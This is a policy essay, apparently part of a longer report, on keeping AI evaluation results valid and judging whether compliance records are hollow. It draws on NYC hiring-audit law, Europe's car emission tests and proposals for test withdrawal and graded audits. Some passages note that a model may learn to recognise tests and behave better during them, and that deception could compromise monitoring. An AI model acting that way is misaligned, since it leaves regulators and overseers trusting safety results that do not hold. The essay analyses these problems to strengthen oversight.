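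Every trigger needs somebody to report the change, and the company that made it has a reason to call it minor. Outsiders can now do some of the checking cheaply. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them. These vary a little from call to call, so the researchers average them over many calls in two periods and calculate

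S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where n is the number of tokens seen, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second period. An unusually large S suggests that something has changed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks of one service would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

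The team monitored 189 services from ten companies for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 services run by OpenAI. This is some evidence that not every company constantly changes its models, and it makes Facchini's result for GPT-4.1 a little more surprising. The two findings are compatible, though, because the monitoring ended in December 2025 and OpenAI could have made changes in 2026.

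Only 23% of the services that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned log probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output and costs one-thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method. Neither method shows whether a change matters for safety, so an alarm gives a regulator reason to ask the company what it did and to run further tests.

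### Validity windows and tool qualification

A regulator can require whoever relies on a result to show that it still holds, rather than wait for someone to prove that it is out of date. One way is to set a validity window, a stated period after which a result no longer counts unless somebody renews it. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, propose attaching a window to every evaluation score. Ratings by crowd workers might last for weeks, a controlled study with people for months, and a formal proof indefinitely. When the window closes, the score's reliability falls to a floor that means "uncertain, not disproved".

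Gilda and Gilda don't give a figure for the floor, but the sound test in the earlier invented example suggests one. Before any test, the chance that a model was dangerous was 20%, and a pass lowered it to 2.7%. If the model has since changed so much that the pass says nothing about it, the chance goes back to 20%. If q is the probability that such a change has happened, the regulator's estimate should be

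2.7% × (1 − q) + 20% × q.

If the chance of such a change, q, is 25%, the estimate is 7.0%. A regulator who accepts at most 5% would have to stop relying on the pass once q exceeds about 13%.

This gives a rough way to set the length of a window. Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate and each one invalidated the old result, q would reach 13% after about two months. That estimate is too pessimistic for most services, because many changes are trivial and some companies had none. But it shows why a window should depend on how often a company changes its models as well as on the quality of the test. Gilda and Gilda leave the effect of such windows to future research, so nobody yet knows which lengths work.

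They also propose capping how much each kind of evidence can count, since a team could otherwise cheat by rerunning the same test just to reset the date. Crowd ratings, for instance, never get a reliability above 0.70, however recent they are. The cap prevents a team from turning weak evidence into strong evidence by repeating it, but it doesn't help if a good test has become less valid over time, so renewing a result should include checking the test as well as the model.

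Aviation has an older version of the same idea. Engineers use software tools to write or check the code that runs on aircraft. Before relying on a tool in place of a manual check, they have to qualify it by showing that it is dependable enough for that use, under a standard called DO-330, published in 2011. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, argues that documents governing AI systems, such as a model's standing instructions, should follow a similar rule. In Zietsman's account, a qualification lapses when the context changes unless the applicant shows that it still holds, and a change to the tool requires requalification.

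The aviation sources describe a more flexible procedure, in which any change calls for analysis but doesn't always mean starting again. Under Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013), an engineer can reuse a tool without further work if its version, requirements, data and operating environment are all the same and the new use needs no higher level of qualification. If only the environment has changed, such as through a new workstation, the user may be able to show that the earlier tests still represent the new environment. If the tool has changed, an impact analysis identifies which checks to repeat. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (FAA, 2017), is broadly similar. For many checking tools qualified under the previous standard, it calls for an impact analysis after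 a change, followed by either renewed verification under the old process or requalification under DO-330.

The first step of this rule would be hard to meet for AI. A company that buys access to a model usually cannot confirm that the version is still the same, so it could not claim that nothing had changed. The impact analysis would also be harder. An engineer can often trace which functions of an ordinary program a change affects, but further training a model on one subject can alter its answers on others, so much of the analysis would have to be new testing. Pothon also notes that a tool is qualified only for use on a specific system. The same caution makes sense for a model that a hospital has tested for one task and wants to use for another.

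### Does every change need a new test?

Some tests are much easier to repeat than others. One of Facchini's runs made all 5,400 calls to Claude in a little over an hour, and an automated test like that could be repeated after every announced change. SecureBio's outside assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 working days, so repeating it after each new filter would waste the time of scarce experts. A sensible arrangement is to monitor the model with simple checks, run a short automated test when something changes, and call in the experts if that test shows a relevant difference or the model is new.

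Companies that use a model can do part of this checking themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes "compatibility gates", automatic checks that block an update until someone has reviewed any failure to meet the company's safety and performance standards. These gates work only while the old version is still available. A company given three months' notice of its withdrawal has to finish its tests and any repairs in that time, switch to a model it hasn't approved, or stop using the service.

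Another objection is that testing each model is unnecessary if the finding applies to the whole class. Facchini's results partly support this, since anyone who assumed in 2025 that the next models would also favour elite founders would have been right. Facchini therefore suggests auditing classes of models by testing a property across a company's successive models. That would be enough for an employer who wants to know whether to expect a certain bias, but not for a rule that limits the size of the bias or measures it only in the amounts paid.

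A finding that a model has a dangerous ability is more likely to hold for later models than a finding that it lacks one. If a model can help someone break into a company's network, its successors probably can too, so a regulator can reasonably keep the safeguards in place without waiting for another test. But if the model could not do it, the finding should expire when a more capable model replaces the one tested.

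## Judging whether a compliance record is hollow

Each file in a compliance record may meet the law while the record as a whole reveals almost nothing about the risk. A regulator with results from many developers, or from one developer over several years, can learn more than any single result would show. The regulator can check whether the results ever vary, whether anyone acted on them, and whether people outside the process find the same thing.

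### Why stale tests survive

A stale test can stay in use without anyone acting dishonestly. A developer whose models score well has little reason to look for a harder test, especially if its rivals keep the easier one. European carmakers faced this problem with the laboratory test for fuel use. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) points out that manufacturers who reported realistic figures were at a disadvantage, because rivals with less realistic figures could meet their emission targets more cheaply.

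Regulators want results they can compare from year to year, and a new test makes it harder to compare new results with old ones. It also affects anything that depends on the score. Many EU countries based car taxes on the laboratory figure, so a more realistic test would have raised the tax on unchanged cars unless governments also adjusted the rates.

Auditors are usually hired to complete a procedure, and a client who dislikes the result can hire somebody else next year. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues published a field experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers then assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people re-check their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected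 cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

### Audit as ritual and compliance as symbol

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had spread through British public life well beyond company accounts, and that much of it had become ritual. Outsiders find it hard to judge work such as teaching or medicine directly, so auditors check the organisation's own controls, for example whether it has a policy and whether somebody signed the form. The organisation then learns to produce the records that auditors look for. Those records may stop reflecting the real work, or the real work may change to suit the records. Either way, the audit reassures people even if it reveals very little. An inspector of AI developers could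 make the same mistake by confirming that a company has an evaluation policy, a review board and a signature on every report, without checking whether its tests would detect a dangerous model.

Power's critics thought he had claimed too much. His book relies more on argument and examples than on measurement, so it cannot establish how common empty audits are. In 2000, Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey examined British health care, policing and schools, and found more mixed evidence of an "audit society" than the phrase suggests. The idea is also hard to refute if people apply it carelessly, since a believer can dismiss a clean report as ritual and cite a damning one as proof that earlier audits were worthless.

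The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to civil-rights laws that banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do. In *Working Law* (2016), she argues that employers created visible structures such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Other employers copied these because they looked like compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination. Judges then began to accept the structures as evidence of compliance, so employers had helped to define the law that bound them. AI developers could similarly help to define the EU's phrase "state of the art" if the AI Office based its meaning on whatever tests most developers already ran.

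However, some of these structures do work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed hundreds of American workplaces over three decades. Those that made particular people responsible for diversity later had more women and Black men in management, while diversity training made little difference. Edelman herself accepted that a symbolic structure could have real effects. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from a formal procedure alone whether compliance is real or empty, and has to find out what changed after the organisation adopted the procedure.

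### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful case because outsiders have examined both the filings and their enforcement. Since July 2023 an employer may not use certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, as NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains. (DCWP is the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.)

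The audit's main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, auditors instead use the share of each group that scores above the median. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so under that law an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

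The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) explains that auditors can calculate it without knowing who was qualified, which makes it practical but means that equal ratios don't establish fair treatment. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used invented applicants with scores from a random-number generator, so the results couldn't provide any information about the tool.

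Missing data can also change the answer. Suppose that another 25 people applied in the example and nobody recorded their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the possible range for a group by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to it:

selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown).

The women's rate could be as low as 40 / 125 = 32%, which gives a ratio of 0.64, or as high as 65 / 125 = 52%, slightly above the men's rate. The published ratio of 0.8 would therefore be compatible with a serious disadvantage for women or none at all.

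An overall ratio can also hide disparities within the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. The impact ratio was therefore about 0.93, which would concern few auditors. But the ratio between the sexes was 0.786 for shortlisting to mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs, and pay gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors.

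For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn after the law took effect, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. These counts do not establish mass evasion, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they use it, and each employer decides whether its own use is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

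There is better evidence that some employers withhold audits. In a companion study, several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit can make financial sense because the fine for each violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help somebody bring a more expensive discrimination case.

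If employers publish selectively, the published audits will look better than the tools in use. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 40 find a ratio below 0.8. Half of the 60 employers with good results publish them, but only four of the other 40 do. Good results then make up 30 of the 34 published audits (88%), compared with 60% of all the audits. *Null Compliance* found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 measurements, as one would expect if employers published selectively, though the tools may also have been fair by this measure.

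Later evidence makes the published record look less uniformly favorable. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because one audit contains many ratios and the later collection was much larger. However, 83% of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. Among the ratios for which the researchers could calculate a range, 70% could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, and 28% under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

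Evasion and hollow filing are separate problems. An employer who uses a covered tool and publishes nothing is evading the law, and inspectors could stop this. But the law lets an employer rely on an audit that pools data from other companies, even if little or none of the data comes from the employer's own applicants. An employer who publishes such an audit has complied, and more inspections would not make the result more informative.

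The city did little inspecting in any case. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department, so having few complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

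Timko and Schmidt, who write for a firm that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers published the results. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why it received so few complaints or to investigate fully the violations the Comptroller had flagged.

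The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Stricter enforcement should reduce evasion, but it won't change what the impact ratio measures.

### Europe's laboratory test for cars

Nobody has an independent measure of how much discrimination the tools cause in New York. Europe had an independent measure of fuel use, so researchers could see an official test become less accurate over more than 15 years.

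The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) was a laboratory test of cars on rollers. It produced the official figures for fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions, which are proportional to each other. Regulators last amended it in the 1990s. In 2009 the EU set mandatory CO₂ targets for new cars and used NEDC results to decide whether carmakers had met them or faced penalties. An earlier edition of the same series, *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), notes that the NEDC was never meant to measure average fuel use and that carmakers could exploit some of its features to get low results.

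Tietge and colleagues compared official figures with data on about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries, including fuel cards, magazine road tests and Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers record their mileage and the fuel they buy. They defined the gap as

(real-world emissions − official emissions) / official emissions.

The gap rose from about 8% for cars new in 2001 to 39% for cars new in 2017. The table uses only the Spritmonitor estimates, which give a slightly smaller gap.

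| Year | Official average (g of CO₂ per km) | Estimated average on the road | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Carmakers met the 2015 target of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre two years early, but their new cars still emitted about 166 grams on the road, only 16 less than in 2001. The record was not completely hollow, since about 19 of the 51 grams cut on paper by 2017 were real. But a regulator relying on the official figures would have thought progress was almost three times as large as it was.

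Drivers who record their fuel use are not a random sample. This could bias the estimated size of the gap, but it would explain the gap's growth only if the bias had also grown. The Spritmonitor results matched those from a household survey designed to represent the German population.

Most of the growth probably came from carmakers learning to do well on the test. Before a laboratory test, engineers measure a car's air and rolling resistance so that the rollers can reproduce them. Carmakers measured lower resistance than independent testers did, and one study that Tietge and colleagues cite attributes more than a third of the gap to this difference. Another study attributes more than half of the gap to tolerances in the laboratory procedure, but the two estimates were made separately and can't be added together. The gap also tended to jump when a carmaker redesigned a model, as one would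 expect if engineers were designing for the test. Some causes were more innocent, such as air conditioning, which became standard but which testers left off.

ICCT (2017), from the same research organisation as the series, reports that the gap also grew in the United States and Japan between 2001 and 2014, but less than in the EU. This suggests that a growing gap is a common problem and that its size depends on the test and the rules around it.

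The decay of the NEDC and Volkswagen's fraud, which came to light in 2015, were separate problems that are easy to confuse. Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that recognised an official test and switched on the full controls for nitrogen oxides, a different pollutant. Clean Energy Wire (2024) describes this as deliberate cheating. The CO₂ gap did not depend on illegal software, so punishing Volkswagen could not have fixed the test. The gap had been growing for more than a decade, appeared in every data source, and was still about 39% two years after the scandal.

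From 2017 the EU phased in a new laboratory procedure, the WLTP. It also required new cars to carry fuel meters from 2021. According to the European Environment Agency, the Commission must monitor the readings to ensure that the official values stay representative. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed readings from about 8 million cars. Cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, emitted 18% more than their official figures in 2021 and 19% more in 2023, so the new test was much closer to reality than the old one had become. But plug-in hybrids emitted about five times their official figure in 2023, mainly because the test is based on more electric driving than people actually do. The campaign group T&E puts the 2024 figure at six times in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*.

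The meters also showed a weakness in the older road data. For combustion cars from the same years, Spritmonitor data showed a gap of only 11% to 12%. An independent measure can therefore show that a trend exists but give the wrong size for it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Regulators can compare a car's laboratory result with the fuel it burns on the road, which any driver can measure. They have no similar figure to compare with an AI test result, because the catastrophes that the EU's Code of Practice covers are rare or have never happened. The laboratory and road figures for cars also share a unit, so a regulator who knew that the gap was 39% could multiply the official average by 1.39 to get a fair estimate of emissions on the road. But nobody knows how to convert a score on a virology test into the probability of an attack.

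The NEDC took many years to become seriously misleading, while coding benchmarks have gone out of date in months. Researchers published the first of these reports on cars in 2012, after the gap had been growing for a decade. A similar delay in AI would outlast several generations of models.

An AI model that recognises a test and behaves better during it has much the same effect as Volkswagen's software. But somebody at Volkswagen had to write that software, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

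Incident reports are the closest thing AI has to road data, and they are easy to misread. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars. California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report disengagements, which are times when the automated system stopped driving. Companies chose their own routes and conditions, and the reports left out testing on private roads and in simulations, so a company with fewer disengagements did not necessarily have a safer car. The state described the reports as records of each company's activity, not a comparison between companies.

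Federal crash reports have a different flaw, because they count crashes without adjusting for distance driven. A company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles looks worse than one with 20 crashes in 2 million, but it has half the crash rate. Lin and colleagues note that even with the distances, establishing a difference in severe crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

A regulator comparing AI developers by their reported incidents would need to know how many people used each model, what they used it for, and how closely each developer monitored that use. Otherwise, the developer that looked hardest for misuse might appear to have the most dangerous model.

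### What frontier developers have reported

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight AI developers had published about elicitation with what Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires. It found relevant information from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It marked the entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba "Not Mentioned".

The three developers that reported their methods differed in how much detail they gave. Google DeepMind reported giving Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tasks and 50 retries in tests of deception. Anthropic reported that it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on biological and similar threats using a variant trained not to refuse requests, and that it revised its prompts after studying the model's failures. OpenAI reported giving GPT-5 up to 12 attempts at some hacking tasks. It also described further training and special prompting but did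 not specify which evaluations used them, so a reader could not tell how hard OpenAI had pushed the model on a particular risk.

These entries are evidence of what developers reported, which may differ from what they did. A company may have tested its model thoroughly and published nothing, or listed many methods but put too little effort into using them.

As in New York, an outsider who finds nothing published cannot tell whether the developer has broken a rule. Meta had refused to sign the Code, which binds only its signatories. Llama 4, Grok-4 and DeepSeek's R1 were all on the market before the Act's duties began in August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply. Still, the comparison shows that for five of the eight models, readers had no published basis for judging whether a low score on a dangerous ability meant that the model was safe or that the developer had put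 too little effort into the test.

Later evidence is mixed. Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders still cannot verify that the model a company serves is the one it tested. But after SecureBio reported a fault in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI changed the model in response. That would be unlikely if the record were purely hollow, though one case doesn't show that the other tests were valid.

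### Signs of a hollow record

Each sign in the table gives a reviewer reason to ask for more evidence, but none is proof, because each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Every model passes | The models are safe, or the developer fixes faults before it files | Results for earlier versions, including failures |
| No result has ever changed a decision | Every result was well within the limit | A record, written before the test, of which result would have stopped the release |
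| The report states no limits | The public version is only a summary | The full report, with the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold |
| Nobody outside measures outcomes | The harm is too rare to count, or the data are confidential | A partial measure, such as attempted misuse that monitors caught |
| Several companies file identical results | They use the same tool and pooled their data lawfully | The share of the data that came from each company |
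| The auditor has never published a fail | Clients with bad results keep them private | The auditor's full list of results, with names removed |

A run of passes is weaker evidence than it appears. In the invented example from the start, 20% of models are dangerous, and the sound test passes 74% of all models. Ten models chosen at random would all pass it about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). The decayed test passes 89% of models, so all ten would pass about 31% of the time, which makes a run of ten passes about six times as likely with the decayed test. But if the developer submits only safe models, both tests would pass all ten about 35% of the time, and the run would not help the regulator tell the sound test from the decayed one. Later passes therefore deserve more trust if the developer can show that the test caught a dangerous earlier version.

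A record that shows few of these signs may still be hollow. The NEDC would have looked sound on most of them in 2013. Its results varied from car to car, governments used them to set taxes, and carmakers faced penalties if they missed their targets. Fuel records from ordinary drivers exposed the problem. A reviewer with time to check only one sign should therefore look for an outside measure of outcomes, even a rough one.

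## Requiring evidence that tests remain fit for purpose

Carmakers never had to show that results from Europe's laboratory test still matched those on the road, so the gap could grow for more than a decade while every filing complied. A law that requires an AI test can avoid this by also requiring evidence that the test still works. Caban compares a benchmark score without such evidence to a clinical measurement without data on the instrument, and calls both incomplete.

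A drafter can demand the evidence in four ways, and can combine them.

| Option | What the developer files | Who checks it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared assumptions | Everything that must be true for the result to be reassuring, with reasons | Outside experts | Little to write, much more to review |
| Evaluation records | The settings, limits and retirement status of each test | Software, then any reader | Low if software collects the data |
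| Withdrawal of tests | An updated report whenever a test it used is withdrawn | A public authority or the test's publisher | Staff to review tests, plus re-testing |
| Graded audits | Whatever the auditor needs to see | An independent auditor | About $300,000 for the simplest audit, several million dollars a year for the deepest |

The audit figures are estimates that their proponents call very uncertain.

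### Declared assumptions

A low score on a test of dangerous ability is reassuring only if several assumptions hold. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers list and justify these assumptions. Developers would publish the list unless it could help an attacker, and outside experts would judge the justifications.

For a model that already exists, the list has three main entries:

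- The developer has considered every way in which the model could cause serious harm.
- The test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones.
- The testers brought out the model's full ability.

A test task is a good stand-in for a dangerous task only if a model that fails the first could not do the second. Suppose a test requires a model to plan a laboratory procedure from scratch. A model could fail that test and still be dangerous if an attacker only needed it to spot mistakes in someone else's plan.

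Developers also use tests to predict whether their next model will be dangerous. They look for precursors, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this method. Developers must have foreseen the next model's threats, chosen good stand-in tasks for the precursors and got the model to show those precursors fully. The precursors must appear before the dangerous ability, and early enough for the developer to notice and stop. Developers must also track everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms, and use this information to make accurate forecasts.

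Such a method can easily fail because it relies on an assumption about timing. If the dangerous ability appears once training compute has doubled since the precursor appeared, a developer that tests only after each fourfold increase in compute could miss the warning.

When a developer cannot justify an assumption behind a test, Barnett and Thiergart would limit conclusions from the result to the specific tasks tested. For high-risk systems, they would halt development unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability". They would still run the tests, because even a result with unjustified assumptions can reveal a danger.

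That standard is demanding because all the assumptions have to be true at once. If each of the three assumptions for an existing model is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only about 86%. To reach 95% overall, each would have to be about 98.3% likely.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify their assumptions about misuse by people, since testers can consult experts and work with a less restricted version of the model than attackers get. For a model acting on its own, testers would have to anticipate strategies that no human had thought of, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to justify assuming that testers could do this. A regulator who applied their rule literally would therefore have to stop work on the most capable models.

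Supporters may welcome that result. But a regulator who is unwilling to stop development will be tempted to accept weak reasons, and the declaration will become a formality. A sentence such as "we consulted experts and identified all relevant threats" would be enough. The amount of reading would add to the temptation. If 15 companies each justified ten assumptions for each of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, reviewers would have 600 justifications to read for a single generation of models.

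A drafter can reduce the pressure by making "we cannot justify this" an acceptable answer with a milder consequence than a halt. For example, the developer might lose the right to cite the test as evidence of safety and have to rely on its safeguards instead. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests asking in such cases whether the same decision would be justified under each possibility the evidence leaves open. It also recommends setting the standard of evidence before the test where feasible, so that a developer cannot choose one to suit its score.

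No regulator appears to have adopted the full proposal. The EU's Code comes closest, because signatories must state the conditions under which their justification would fail.

### Records that state limits and plans for retirement

A less confrontational option is to require a standard record for every test. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public website that assembles such records from existing sources. It covers 635 benchmarks, 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. For each result, a reader can see whether there is enough detail to repeat the test, how much documentation exists, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. The site shows gaps in reporting without giving grades or pass marks.

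For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the team could not find one or more of the basic settings needed to repeat the run, such as the limit on answer length. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and developers supplied none.

Outside confirmation was also rare, since 98.2% of pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the threshold does not adjust for the number of questions in a test.

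The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the team looked for, equivalent to three of 28 fields. None of the 635 benchmarks had an entry in the field that records whether a benchmark is still active, has been withdrawn or has a successor.

These figures partly reflect how the team collected the data. The retirement field is new and voluntary, and the software does not fill it in automatically, so publishers may have retired benchmarks even though the count is zero. The team also had detailed descriptions for only 211 of the benchmarks, and some of the missing documentation may exist in places the software did not search. Still, a regulator could not currently use this record to find out which tests had expired.

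A duty to keep such records would be a small burden on developers, because software collects most of the data. But it could easily become a formality. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the completeness score measures whether a field is filled in, not whether the answer is any good. If a law required 90% completeness, a developer could write "results may not generalise" in the field for known limits and get credit for it.

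A drafter should therefore ask publishers for a few commitments that others can check. If a publisher says "we will withdraw this test once three models score above 90%", anyone can check whether it did so, whereas "we will review this test regularly" is too vague to check.

The site is running, but participation is voluntary. The team plans to integrate the records with Hugging Face and is in contact with government AI institutes, including those of the United States and Britain.

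### Withdrawing a test

Records help readers notice a bad test, but a developer can keep using it until somebody with authority withdraws it. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) propose a withdrawal procedure in *Deprecating Benchmarks*. They list seven reasons for withdrawing a test and expect others to emerge.

| Reason | Example or explanation |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Models score close to the maximum on GSM8K |
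| Contamination | Models have memorised the questions |
| Statistical bias | A model that calls every case normal does well because most cases are normal |
| Labelling errors | Researchers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed in MMLU |
| Obsolete task | A reasoning test gives marks for unscrambling words |
| Failed assumptions | A test asks for one fact from a long text, but real users need several facts combined |
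| Changes in meaning | Words or social conventions have changed since the publisher wrote the labels |

They deliberately set no thresholds and compare the list to case law, where precedents build up over time. The list is therefore adaptable, but an authority using it would have to decide for itself whether a top score of 94% counts as saturation. Developers whose models do well on the test would argue that it does not.

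The procedure has three phases. First, reviewers assess which parts of the benchmark are still sound. If some questions have leaked, a partial withdrawal may be possible, in which the publisher removes those questions and keeps the rest. An obsolete task or a failed assumption usually calls for full withdrawal. Second, the reviewers write a report that gives their reasons, a timetable, any replacement and instructions for interpreting old results. Third, they notify users, ideally through the channels where the benchmark first appeared.

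Publishers know their benchmarks best, but some have moved on to other work or run out of money. San Joaquin and colleagues would therefore let a public authority withdraw a test that it does not own. In one of their scenarios, a university group can no longer maintain its test of whether models help people synthesise controlled chemicals. A government safety institute asks the group to withdraw the test, waits a set period and then withdraws it. In another scenario, the institute withdraws the test immediately because it cannot accept a gap in monitoring. The group appeals, adds the data and compounds that the institute asks for, and publishes a new version, which the institute then recommends.

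Appeals matter because a withdrawal can damage the publisher's reputation and make past claims about a model worthless. At a minimum, the authority would have to name a contact person, set a deadline for its answer and consider partial withdrawal as an alternative. Independent experts would sit on the review board.

San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office publish lists of withdrawn tests, starting with tests for the most dangerous abilities. The Office would find faults in tests by reading developers' reports and published research, testing models itself or consulting experts. Developers with models on the EU market would then have to update their documentation by a deadline.

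They also suggest keeping models off the market if developers tested them on withdrawn benchmarks. Read literally, that would punish a developer who ran a withdrawn benchmark alongside a better test. It would be safer to let developers run any test but disregard results from withdrawn benchmarks.

A sample report invented for the same paper announces in May 2025 that the flawed parts of the original SWE-bench will be withdrawn in November, and it recommends SWE-bench Verified instead. In reality, OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, three months after that deadline. An authority would therefore have to keep reviewing the tests it recommends. Six months' notice is also too long for a test of dangerous abilities. Developers may need time to update their documents, but the authority could stop accepting new results from the test at once.

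A list can become a formality if officials renew it each year without looking at the tests. Any test missing from the list may also start to look approved. The authority should publish the date it last examined each test, so that readers can tell whether a test has passed a review or has never been reviewed.

The AI Office does not appear to have published such a list, but one private body has a working rule on withdrawn tests. MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, publishes AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to 12 kinds of hazardous request. Under the rules set out in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), anyone who publishes a result must give the benchmark version and, if MLCommons has withdrawn that version, declare that the result is "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". Developers may still use old versions internally,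 and researchers may report results from them in scientific papers alongside results from the newest version.

MLCommons can restrict the use of its trademarks, publicly correct a misleading claim or permanently ban a system from the benchmark. These sanctions cost taxpayers nothing, and a legislature could copy the wording. But they affect only companies that want to advertise an AILuminate grade, and MLCommons relies partly on developers' own declarations to find out who has broken the rules.

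### Audits with graded levels of assurance

An audit can reveal more than any record, because auditors can repeat a test and look at what the developer left out. But "audited" can describe anything from a short visit to years of inspection. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much an audit could have found.

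| Level | Time and access | What auditors can catch | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, mainly by sending the model requests | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and some technical access | Cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
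| 3 | Several years, with full access | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

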